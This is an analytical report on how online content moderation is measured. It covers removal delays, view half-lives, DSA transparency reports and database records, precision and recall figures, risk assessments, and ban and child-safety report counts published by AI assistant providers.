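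| Delay | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posting to removal | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Detection to removal | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Report to removal | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Report to reply | 3 hours | 1 minute |

Three of the four figures improve even though the video stays up four hours longer. Only the time from posting to removal measures how long people could see it. The reply time matters to someone who has reported a threat and is waiting for help, but an automatic message can shorten it before anyone has looked at the post.

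The median delay doesn't reflect how long the slowest removals take. If staff remove 60 posts after an hour and 40 after a month, the median is one hour, and it would still be one hour if the 40 had stayed up for a year. The 95th percentile would show these long delays, but it too covers only posts that the company removed. A company that stopped looking for violations more than a week old would improve its median, mean and 95th percentile while leaving more harmful posts up.

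### How quickly posts lose their audience

The cost of a delay depends on how fast people see the post. In the simplest model, the rate of new views halves in every period of length h, the half-life. Removal after time T then prevents this share of all the views the post would have had:

share prevented = 2^(−T/h)

Removing content after 24 hours prevents about one in 17 million of its views if the half-life is one hour, but 91% of them if the half-life is seven days.

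*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives for several services. The table applies the formula to these half-lives, on the assumption that views fade at the same rate as other activity around a post.

| Service | Half-life | Prevented by removal after 1 hour | Prevented by removal after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 18% | almost none |
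| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | less than 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 44% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 99.7% | 92% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | over 99.9% | 99% |

A 24-hour target would therefore achieve very little on Twitter and a great deal on Pinterest.

Some engagement with real posts arrives later than a constant half-life implies. In 2023 a team led by Laura Edelson tracked 2.6 million Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025), posts took a median of three hours to collect half of their engagement (likes, shares, comments and similar reactions). With a constant half-life of three hours, more than 99.99% of engagement would arrive within two days. The actual figure was 83.5%, so late removals can still prevent some engagement.

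### What a 24-hour rule could prevent

Schneider and Rizoiu's own model allows for this long tail. It treats harmful posts like infections, where each one prompts an average of n* more, which prompt others in turn. If n* is 0.75, one post leads on average to 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 harmful posts in total, including itself.

They fitted the model to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or a close variant, all from the second half of 2022. In a typical #climatescam discussion, n* was 0.75 and the half-life was about seven and a half minutes. At 24 hours, the simple formula would leave nothing to prevent. With the slower fading in this model, about 14% of the direct responses are still to come, so removal lowers the average number of direct responses from 0.75 to 0.648. If n*_Δ stands for that lower number, the reduction in all the posts that follow is

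(n* − n*_Δ) / (1 − n*_Δ) = (0.75 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) ≈ 29%

For #americafirst, where n* was 0.44, the reduction was only 13%. The same deadline produces a larger reduction in more contagious discussions, because each post that removal prevents would have prompted more posts.

The percentages that Schneider and Rizoiu call harm reduction are based on modelled counts of posts. Nobody checked whether the tweets were harmful or hurt anyone. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that harmful and harmless tweets on a topic spread alike, and that the platform finds every harmful tweet and removes it exactly 24 hours after posting. Any harmful tweets the platform missed would keep prompting more, so the percentages are optimistic for a platform that removes nothing before 24 hours.

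Blocking a false story within minutes could prevent much more of its spread than blocking it hours later. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* simulates a platform that blocks every post matching search terms for a false story. Blocking within 30 minutes cut total posts about the story by 93.8%, and blocking after four hours cut them by 55.6%. This assumes that the platform can notice the story, check it and act in time, which would be hard for fact-checkers to do in half an hour.

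### Facebook around the Capitol riot

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied real removals using daily records of public Facebook posts by 2,551 US news publishers. The records covered 14 December 2020 to 15 January 2021, a period that included the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. 10,811 of the roughly two million posts disappeared.

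For each of these posts, the team predicted how much engagement it would eventually have received, based on surviving posts from the same page. They then subtracted the engagement it had when they last saw it and called the difference prevented engagement. When they tested the method on 10,000 posts that had stayed up, the predicted total was within 5% of the true one.

In the three weeks before 4 January, removed posts had been up for a median of 21 hours. On Facebook, 90% of engagement on posts arrived within 30 hours. The removals prevented only 21.2% of the predicted engagement.

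Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed in those weeks had gone viral, but they had drawn 45% of the engagement. They also stayed up slightly longer than the others, for a median of 24 hours. In the hour before their typical removal time, viral posts gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for the others. Removing a viral post an hour sooner would therefore have prevented about 200 times as much engagement, but a median delay counts both kinds of post equally.

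After the riot, Facebook announced stricter rules, and on 12 January it began removing older posts. Over the next four days, removed posts had been up for a mean of 152 hours, compared with 23.7 before the riot, while the median rose only from 21 hours to 24. Nearly half of the posts had been up for more than 30 hours, and removing them prevented 0.6% of their predicted engagement. Some of these may not have broken any rule when they were posted, so the long delay may reflect the late policy change more than slow reviewers.

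Goldstein and colleagues could not see who had deleted a post or why. NCMEC, for example, told them that it takes down its own posts about missing children once someone finds the child. But removals followed a similar pattern across many pages, which suggests that Facebook was responsible for most of the removals.

The daily checks cause errors in both directions. They missed every post that Facebook blocked before publication and many that it removed within hours, so moderation looks slower than it was. But a post could also remain online for up to a day after the last check that found it, in which case removing it prevented less than estimated.

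The 2023 study reduced this problem by checking pages every two or six hours. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) reports that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement, not much more than in 2020. Northeastern University notes that most of the removed posts were some form of spam. The result is therefore a poor guide to how quickly Facebook deals with threats or encouragement of self-harm.

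Edelson attributes the problem to a mismatch between a fast feed and slow moderation. If that is right, Facebook could reduce the problem by slowing the feed as well as by speeding up its reviewers. Goldstein and colleagues suggest recommending new posts more gradually, or having people review the few posts likely to go viral before they spread.

### Delays in the EU's database

Under the DSA, platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) explains that each record includes the date the content was created and the date the decision took effect. The difference between these dates is the delay between posting and action, which platforms' own reports usually omit.

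Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Audit of takedown delays across social media* for content that five platforms removed as illegal in 2024.

| Service | Records | Estimated average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These averages cover a small and possibly unusual share of moderation, because the table leaves out content that platforms class as a breach of their own rules, whether or not it is also illegal. Such content makes up more than 99% of what they act on. The mix of content also differs between YouTube and TikTok. About 92% of the YouTube records concerned copyright, with an average delay of 276 days. Delays for hate speech were much closer than the averages in the table, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok.

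In their own reports for 2024, most platforms gave a median of under 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the long delay comes before anyone has detected or reported the content. They are probably right, but the two sets of figures cover different content, and the database has no field for the date of detection or report. Adding that field would let outsiders distinguish slow detection from slow review.

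Truong and colleagues simulated how illegal posts spread among 10,006 accounts, connected by follower links taken from Twitter. At each step, the model removed some of the illegal posts at random, at a rate set to produce a chosen average delay before removal. An average delay of less than nine hours cut the illegal share of users' feeds by at least 95%. With an average delay of one day, views of illegal posts and the number of people who saw any both fell by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made no noticeable difference to the feeds.

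The 60% looks inconsistent with Schneider and Rizoiu's 13% and 29%. The gap arises partly because their model removes every post at exactly 24 hours, while random removal with an average of 24 hours catches about 31% of posts within the first nine hours. The models also measure different outcomes, one views and the other new posts.

The simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones and equally easy to detect, and that users see only what the accounts they follow have posted or shared. These assumptions fit Twitter better than YouTube, where videos keep getting views for much longer. If a hateful video has a half-life of 8.8 days and removal times vary as in the simulation, an average delay of 12 days would still prevent about half of its views. An average delay of 286 days would prevent only about 4%. Removal after the same delay can therefore be nearly useless on one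 service and quite effective on another.

Trends in the database are hard to interpret too. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.58 billion decisions by eight platforms between March and October 2024. The average delay rose steadily on six of them, particularly from late August. Moderation may have become slower, or platforms may have gone back to remove older posts after the European elections in June. Such a clean-up would raise the average delay while reducing the amount of harmful material. LinkedIn did something similar on 11 September, when it acted on a batch of comments flagged as election misinformation about 45 days after users posted them.

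Some of the dates are wrong or suspicious. X reported a delay of zero in every record, and Truong and colleagues left X out of their audit. They also discarded 2,949 TikTok records with a creation date of 1 January 2000, which would have added about 280 days to a simple average for TikTok.

Researchers also measure the delay between a decision and its arrival in the database, which *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls upload delay. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram sent no records for two days at the end of July 2025 and caught up on 1 August. A gap like this hinders outside scrutiny but does not affect how long users could see a post.

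### Legal deadlines

Laws and court orders also start the clock at different points.

| Rule | Deadline | Starts with | Required step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content (2021) | 1 hour | An order from a national authority | Removal or blocking |
| EU code of conduct on hate speech (2016, voluntary) | 24 hours for most valid reports | A report | Review, and removal if necessary |
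| Germany's NetzDG (before the DSA) | 24 hours if obviously illegal, generally 7 days otherwise | A complaint | Removal or blocking |
| New Mexico order against Meta (2026) | 48 hours | A user's report of child sexual exploitation | Review by a person |

The DSA requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" once they know of it and to handle reports "in a timely manner". It sets no fixed number of hours, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as its limit.

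All of these deadlines start after the user posts. If a post has a half-life of three hours and nobody reports it for 12 hours, it has had 94% of the views it would ever get, so removing it instantly would prevent only 6%. Even the one-hour limit for terrorist content starts only after an authority has found the material and issued an order. Attacks on refugees fell after NetzDG took effect, but the studies of that law can't show whether its deadlines were the reason.

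The New Mexico First Judicial District Court gave Meta 48 hours to review a report but set no deadline for removal, so Meta could meet that deadline and still take days to act. Two days is also a long time for a child whom an adult is threatening. For reports of unwanted sexual advances, the order requires "prompt feedback" to the person who reported but sets no time limit.

A fixed deadline can also distort priorities. A team that must answer every report within 24 hours has a reason to handle a minor complaint that is 23 hours old before a new threat that thousands of people are viewing. Once a report has missed the deadline, handling it soon doesn't improve the team's result on that measure.

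### The cost of haste

Reviewers who have less time will probably make more mistakes, and a company that faces fines for lateness has a reason to remove doubtful posts without checking them properly. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour removal deadline, partly because platforms could not wait for a judge to decide whether a post was illegal.

There is little direct evidence of how many mistakes speed causes. Truong and colleagues cite a Future of Free Speech study of comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal, depending on the country and service. But a legal comment can still break a platform's rules, and some users may have deleted their own. The figures also don't separate fast removals from slow ones, so they can't show how many mistakes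 speed causes.

Companies can avoid part of the trade-off by showing a doubtful post to fewer people while they review it. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts one hour after they are published, and 600 of them break the rules. Each post has a half-life of three hours, and reviewers make no mistakes and finish six hours after publication.

| Policy | Views of violating posts prevented | Harmless posts removed | Views that harmless posts lose |
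|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything at hour 1 | 79% | 400 | 79% |
| Wait for review, then remove | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Cut views by 90% from hour 1 until review ends | 74% | 0 | 49% |

Temporary demotion prevents almost as many harmful views as immediate removal, without taking down any harmless posts. But harmless posts that are demoted still lose about half their audience, and the people who wrote them may never find out why. A platform could make up for this by promoting cleared posts afterwards, though this would do little for breaking news.

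*Remove or Reduce* argues that platforms should suppress speech only as much as is needed to prevent harm, which favours demoting content over removing it where demotion is enough. It also distinguishes content that does harm even with little exposure from other harmful content. Demotion is a weak response to a post that reveals where a stalking victim lives, because the victim is in danger if the stalker sees it, even if few other people do.

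Some violating posts on Meta's platforms stayed up for days during extra review. In September 2026, Meta's longtime head of content policy testified in New Mexico's privacy case against the company that this was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing an acceptable post by a high-profile account, according to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*. But high-profile accounts tend to have the largest audiences, and most of a Facebook post's audience sees it within two days. Extra review without demotion therefore allows the longest delays where they expose the most people, although wrongly silencing a candidate in the week before an election would also be serious.

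### Counting views before removal

For public posts, views before removal are a better measure than hours before removal. Suppose a company removes one post after ten minutes and 50,000 views, and another after ten days and three views. By time-to-action, the first removal looks better, but if the posts do harm by being seen, the first post probably did more harm. Facebook justified its prevalence metric in the same way.

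Goldstein and colleagues recommend that platforms publish how long posts stay up, how many people see them before removal, and what share of the potential audience never saw them because they were removed. The last metric comes closest to measuring what moderation achieves, but it depends on predicting how many people would have seen each post. A company that overestimated that number could overstate the effect of its moderation, and outsiders would struggle to check. Views before removal can be counted directly, and an auditor can compare the count with the company's logs. An average would hide the viral posts, so the company should also publish the total and the number of posts that passed, say, 10,000 views.

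Like hours before removal, views before removal cover only the posts a company removes. A violating post with a million views adds nothing to the figure if it stays up, so a company could improve its result by leaving up the violations with the most views. Prevalence guards against this because it includes views of violations the company never removed.

Comparing the two figures also helps show whether slow removal is the main problem. Suppose the company estimates from prevalence that violating posts received a million views in a week, and its logs show that 300,000 of those views were of posts it later removed. Even instant removal of those posts would prevent only 30% of the exposure. The other 70% came from posts that the company missed or wrongly cleared, so it would do better to improve detection and review than to respond faster.

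Time remains the better measure when danger grows by the hour and depends little on how many people see the content. A teenager being blackmailed over a nude photograph may be the only person who sees the messages. The company should separately publish the time from the report until a human reviewer reads it and stops the contact, including how long the slowest 5% of cases take.

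## What Digital Services Act reports can and cannot show

Companies choose which figures go into a voluntary safety report and how to calculate them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits that choice by requiring a common format, which makes companies' activity easier to compare. But the law requires few figures on whether their decisions were right and none on whether anyone was harmed.

### Three sources of information

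Services publish transparency reports once a year, and online platforms also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU publish their reports every six months. They must also assess the risks of their services every year and undergo an independent audit.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the templates for transparency reports. The table divides each source's contents into operational and evaluation metrics.

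| Source | Operational metrics | Evaluation metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Government orders, user notices, actions, complaints, outside disputes, suspensions for misuse, median handling times, moderators by language | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation; exposure to prohibited content |
| Database | One record per decision, including its grounds, the restriction, dates and any use of automation | None |
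| Risk assessments and audits | No fixed list | No fixed list |

Companies measure the median time to act on a user's notice from when the notice arrives, and they may leave out notices on which they took no action. A company could therefore take months to reject valid reports of threats without affecting the median.

Companies report exposure to prohibited content in a free-text box, where the figure is easy to overlook. They must give a measure such as the share of views that went to this content and, where applicable, estimate how many views it received before they acted. In its own report for the second half of 2025, Snap put its violative view rate at about 0.01%. The template sets no sampling method, so these figures are no easier to compare between companies than voluntary ones.

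Eight social platforms sent the database 630 million records in the second half of 2025. But the records don't include the posts themselves, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a decision was right.

### The first harmonised reports

The largest services published their first reports in the new format in February 2026, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said people could now easily compare moderation volumes across platforms and check the reports against the database at scale.

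Trujillo and colleagues did that check for eight platforms. They compared the number of actions in each source, looked for gaps and delays in the database, and scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules, and its two columns should match.

| Service | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
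| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the totals in the report and the database are within about 10% of each other. This is reassuring about their record-keeping, but each company supplies both of its own numbers, so agreement can't show that its decisions were right. For YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn, the report lists more than 25 times as many actions as the database.

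Snapchat's figures for user notices differ in the opposite direction. The database attributes 1.76 million of Snapchat's actions to notices of illegal content, while Snapchat's report lists 2,961. A change in classification may explain this. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat's reported notices about child sexual exploitation and abuse fell from 50,000 a month to about 100 because the company had changed how it reports them. Anyone unaware of the change might think the problem had almost disappeared. Classification can't explain the whole mismatch, though, because all of Snapchat's database records come to only 2.45 million.

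X sent almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days. It then submitted records a median of 31 days after each decision and marked nearly all of them as made without automation, even though it usually acted on the day the content appeared. Yet Trujillo and colleagues gave X's transparency report 4.67 out of 5, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest score. The score reflects whether a report is complete, consistent and correctly formatted, so a company could score well while moderating badly.

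Errors in user numbers distort rates based on them. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The Danish centre calculated that YouTube took about 10,000 actions per million EU users each month, compared with TikTok's 293,000. If YouTube counts many people more than once, its true rate is higher. Even with correct user numbers, the comparison couldn't show which service was safer, because it is based on counts of actions.

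The centre also found that platforms had put about 240 million decisions into unclear "other" categories, including 91% of Snapchat's and 70% of Facebook's. A researcher studying self-harm or fraud can't tell how many of those decisions are relevant.

Facebook took nine actions for every 100 items that people reported as illegal, while X took 64. People may send Facebook more mistaken reports, or Facebook may reject more valid ones. Facebook took just three actions per 100 items reported by trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national regulators recognise for their expertise in illegal content. Mistaken reports are a less likely explanation for that rate, but the rules for counting actions may help explain it. The published totals imply that trusted flaggers' notices to Facebook listed about 17 items each on average, and many notices concerned fraud. Suspending one scammer's account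 might deal with all 17 items in a notice but count as one action.

The reports are more informative about resources. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators, and TikTok had cut its number from 27 to 11 since 2023. Harmful posts in Danish may therefore be more likely to stay up, although the staffing figures can't show whether they did.

The second round of reports, covering January to June 2026, was due by the end of August. With two reports in the same format, researchers can look for changes over time, but some changes may come from companies correcting faults in their first reports. Companies must describe any substantive change in how they define or calculate their numbers, and researchers need to read those descriptions before treating a rise or fall as a change in moderation.

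### "Indicators of accuracy"

The DSA requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. A company could meet this requirement by reporting accuracy in the narrow sense, meaning the share of all decisions that were correct, which is close to 100% whenever violations are rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argued in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the phrase should mean precision and recall.

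Precision and recall each relate to a right that the law protects. Wrongful removals, which lower precision, interfere with freedom of expression. Missed hate speech, which lowers recall, leaves people exposed to discrimination. A company that published only precision could report a perfect score after removing one obvious violation and leaving up thousands of others.

Recall is harder to estimate because the company has to find out how many rule-breaking posts it missed. Suppose users publish 10 million posts, and the company labels a random sample and finds that 0.1% break the rules. That implies about 10,000 rule-breaking posts, so if the company correctly removed 6,000, its recall is about 60%. Outsiders can't do this calculation with Meta's published prevalence because it is a share of views, not posts. Wei and colleagues recommend grouping posts by classifier score and sampling each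 group separately, to reduce the number of posts that need labelling.

The Commission's templates now require accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo and colleagues collected the results. If a company calculated all three on the same test items, they also reveal what share of those items broke the rules. With accuracy A, precision P and recall R, that share is

(1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P) / P)

The top line is the share of all items that the system got wrong. The bottom line is the number of mistakes (misses and false alarms) per item that broke the rules. The last column of the table gives the result.

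| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
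| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's filing illustrates why accuracy is a poor measure. Its figures imply that about 10,800 of every million items would break the rules, and that the software would catch 16 of those (0.15%). Accuracy would still be 98.9% with the software switched off, because the remaining items break no rules. YouTube may have counted as caught only the violations that software removed without human review, in which case the 0.15% would not mean that nearly all violations stay up.

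A random sample of TikTok's posts would not consist almost entirely of violations, so its high recall may not show how much violating content it catches. Social Media Today describes the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok's systems acted on without human review. If "violating content" means posts that TikTok had already found, the figure measures how much of its enforcement is automated and excludes the violations it missed.

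Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same decisions. Precision of 94% means false alarms are at most 6% of decisions, and recall of 95% means misses are at most 5%. Accuracy should therefore be at least 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%.

Facebook's recall of 52% is the second lowest in the table, but its figures are consistent with a test in which violations were rare, as they are on the real service. A company that runs a realistic test can therefore look worse than one that mostly tests its software on known violations. Companies must describe their method in the report's free text, but the numbers would be far easier to compare if companies had to test on a random sample of all posts.

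The largest services must also report these metrics for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could show where detection is weak. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

### How the EU chose its metrics

Davy argues that the EU largely copied the metrics companies were already publishing. In a 2020 public consultation, the Commission asked companies what their voluntary reports contained, and its list of options closely resembles the metrics the law later required. Some companies, including Facebook, suggested other ways of choosing metrics, but Davy found little sign that the consultation changed the result.

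The resemblance helps explain why counts dominate, but it doesn't prove that the Commission failed to consider alternatives. The templates turned the vague "indicators of accuracy" into separate entries for precision and recall and added the exposure measure, so Davy understates their effect in writing that the rules on report formats did not touch the definitions of metrics. The Commission says that industry groups and civil society organisations suggested simpler reporting. Simpler reports are easier to compare, but this doesn't answer Davy's objection that the law should have started from what the public needs to know.

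Davy is also concerned that a law with a detailed list of metrics is slow to change. The United Kingdom and Australia leave more to their regulators. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom sends the most important services a yearly notice specifying what their transparency reports must contain. It can ask how many users are assumed to have encountered illegal content, which is a closer measure of harm than a removal count. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require companies to answer questions about how they meet the government's safety expectations, and publishes summaries of the answers. Both regulators can change their questions without new legislation, but trends are harder to follow when the questions change from year to year.

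### Risk assessments and audits

The yearly risk assessments could contain better evidence of harm. They must cover risks to public health and to children's physical and mental wellbeing, and companies must adopt "effective" measures against the risks they find. To show that a measure is effective, a company would need to compare what happened to people with and without it.

*Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the 2025 assessments by Snap and YouTube with internal documents from US lawsuits. Both companies listed many safety features but gave no data showing that these reduced risk. For example, YouTube cited reminders to take a break or go to bed, but its internal communications suggest it had not evaluated whether screen-time reminders help people manage their use.

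Snap's assessment featured Family Center, its main tool for parents, but did not disclose how many families use it. Lawyers suing the company put enrolment at less than 0.33% of its teenage users. That figure is uncertain because the exhibit behind it is sealed and the period it covers is unknown. If it is right, and enrolled teenagers face average risks, the tool would prevent less than 0.33% of harm to teenagers even if it fully protected everyone enrolled. An internal document described the tool's original goal as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

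Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, reviewed the 2026 risk assessments available by 1 December, when some were still unpublished. They write that the assessments do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the AI-generated video on the service. Even a complete count would not show whether the labels stopped anyone from being deceived.

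Independent auditors check whether companies comply with the law, not whether users are safer. In 2024, all but one of the 19 services audited received negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A negative conclusion can concern anything from missing paperwork to a serious danger, so the number of negative conclusions does not measure harm. Individual findings can be more useful. For example, Pornhub's auditor has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, and rejected its argument that site-wide age checks would push people to less safe alternatives.

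The Commission has also investigated whether some safety measures work. It fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over sales of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* reports that the Commission found that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly, and that sellers could evade its checks by listing products in the wrong category. This is stronger evidence than a company's own list of safeguards, but it concerns whether dangerous products were on sale, not how many people they injured.

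### An outside measure: TrustLab's searches

Outsiders can collect their own figures instead of relying on those from companies, as TrustLab does with its paid searches. Its measure, which it calls discoverability, is the share of the top five results that are harmful. TrustLab has used it in a report for the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Resnick and colleagues examined the measure's validity, reliability and risk of manipulation.

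TrustLab can't see what users search for, so its searches may be unusual and its findings may not reflect what users normally see. Searching for a conspiracy theory by name tests what someone looking for harmful material can find, while searching for "vaccines" tests what someone might come across by accident. Platforms also personalise results, so accounts that do little except search may see different results from ordinary users.

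Changing the topics can also move the score. If nine topics average 10% harmful results and TrustLab adds a tenth with 20%, the average rises to 11% although no topic has become worse. Resnick and colleagues suggest adjusting the divisor, as stock-market indexes do when their shares change. The ten scores add up to 110 percentage points, so dividing by 11 instead of 10 keeps the index at 10%, and later changes in any topic still move it. TrustLab would also need to choose new topics by their popularity. If it added topics when their results were at their worst, the index would tend to fall as those results returned to normal.

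Labelling errors can also distort the measured share of harmful results. Suppose half the results are harmful, and reviewers recognise 70% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They will label only 40% of results as harmful (35% plus 5%). TrustLab could correct this by having many people label a small sample to estimate how often each label is wrong. In this example, 87.5% of the results labelled harmful are harmful, as are 25% of those labelled harmless. Applying those rates to all the results gives 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is the true share.

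That correction can fail when the share of harmful results changes. If the platform cut harmful results to 20%, reviewers would label 22% of results as harmful, and TrustLab would estimate 39% using the old chances. It would miss most of the improvement unless it calculated new chances or used the reviewers' error rates directly.

Resnick and colleagues recommend testing reliability by repeating the process with different searchers and reviewers to see how much the score varies. Adding new searches on the same topics would help reveal manipulation. If discoverability passed all these tests, it would be a good measure of what searches return, but it would not show how many people make those searches or what happens to them afterwards.

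### Testing the figures against outcomes

The transparency reports are hard to compare with data on harm. Hospitals and police forces usually keep national or local records, but the reports break down only government orders and user numbers by country. A researcher therefore can't compare a platform's actions against self-harm content in Denmark with Danish hospital admissions. The reports also provide only two observations a year, too few to separate the effect of moderation from other changes.

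To test whether an improvement in a DSA figure reduces harm, a researcher would need:

- a random sample of content, including posts that the company left up, to check its precision and recall independently
- the number of harmful posts that each person saw, not just an average
- the dates on which the company changed its rules, software or counting methods
- a separate record of outcomes for the same people or places, such as repeated surveys, hospital admissions or money lost to fraud
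- a comparison group that a safety measure did not reach, ideally chosen at random.

Article 40 of the DSA could supply much of the company data. It lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest services to study risks and the effects of measures against them. Davy notes that this system is now running and could give access to companies' internal evaluation metrics, but will take time to produce results.

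Researchers can also request data that is already public, such as likes and comments, but the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give them adequate access, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Public data is useful for studying what people post, but it doesn't show what each person saw.

Article 40 doesn't cover hospital or bank records, and it doesn't oblige a company to run an experiment, but researchers could use experiments that companies already run. If a platform first introduced a scam filter to randomly chosen users, a research team could request the exposure data for users with and without the filter and ask volunteers from both groups for permission to examine their fraud losses. The team could then see whether the filter reduced losses, and which of the platform's removal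 count, recall and exposure figures best predicted the result.

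## Safety figures published for AI assistants

The DSA now covers ChatGPT and parts of Claude, but its reporting format suits platforms better than private conversations. Most of the other figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish are counts, such as banned accounts and reports to NCMEC. OpenAI has also estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and how much less often the model now responds badly to them. These estimates come closer to measuring harm than the counts do.

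### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has published the same three counts for four half-years, starting with Anthropic (2025). The last two columns are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
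| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic reversed about 1,200 of every million bans in the first period and 3,700 in the second. Banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, so wrongful bans probably became more common, although more lenient reviewers would have produced the same figures.

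The estimated number of wrongful bans depends heavily on who appeals. If reviewers made no mistakes and wronged users were ten times as likely to appeal as other banned users, about 130,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, the estimate rises to 1.2 million.

The reasons for bans may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic said it issued bans for breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The new wording came before the eightfold jump, so it can't explain the jump alone. A breakdown by reason would show how many bans concerned weapons, fraud or threats. OpenAI's main transparency page has no ban or appeal counts to compare with Anthropic's.

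### Child-safety reports and government requests

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, more than eight times the 15,079 that Anthropic sent. The difference is weak evidence that abusers prefer ChatGPT, because the companies differ in products, numbers of users and counting methods. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, and its totals include supplemental reports.

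Anthropic divides its reports by how it found the material. About 84% came from matching uploads against databases of known abuse images, and 13% from a classifier that looks for new ones. Only 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking or other danger to a child. The total therefore mostly reflects what users uploaded to Claude and gives little idea of how often anyone used Claude to harm a child.

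Anthropic's earlier figures can't show a trend either. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, then switched to counting reports. Over that time, it also added classifiers to its description of its detection methods, which had previously mentioned only matching known images. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* similarly warns that a rise in OpenAI's reports can come from changes in automated moderation or in the criteria for reporting.

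OpenAI also counts government requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 requests for account details, 75 for the content of conversations and 10 emergency requests. In the next six months, it received 620, 146 and 28. Governments make these requests, so OpenAI can't raise the number by adjusting a classifier. But the number will increase as more people use ChatGPT and more detectives think of asking for chat records, even if crime involving the assistant stays the same.

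### Assistants under the DSA

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company filled in the EU's template for ChatGPT and several smaller services. OpenAI lists warnings to users as suspensions of service, so anyone who adds up the suspensions will overestimate how many people lost access. OpenAI counts two actions if it hides an item and closes the account behind it.

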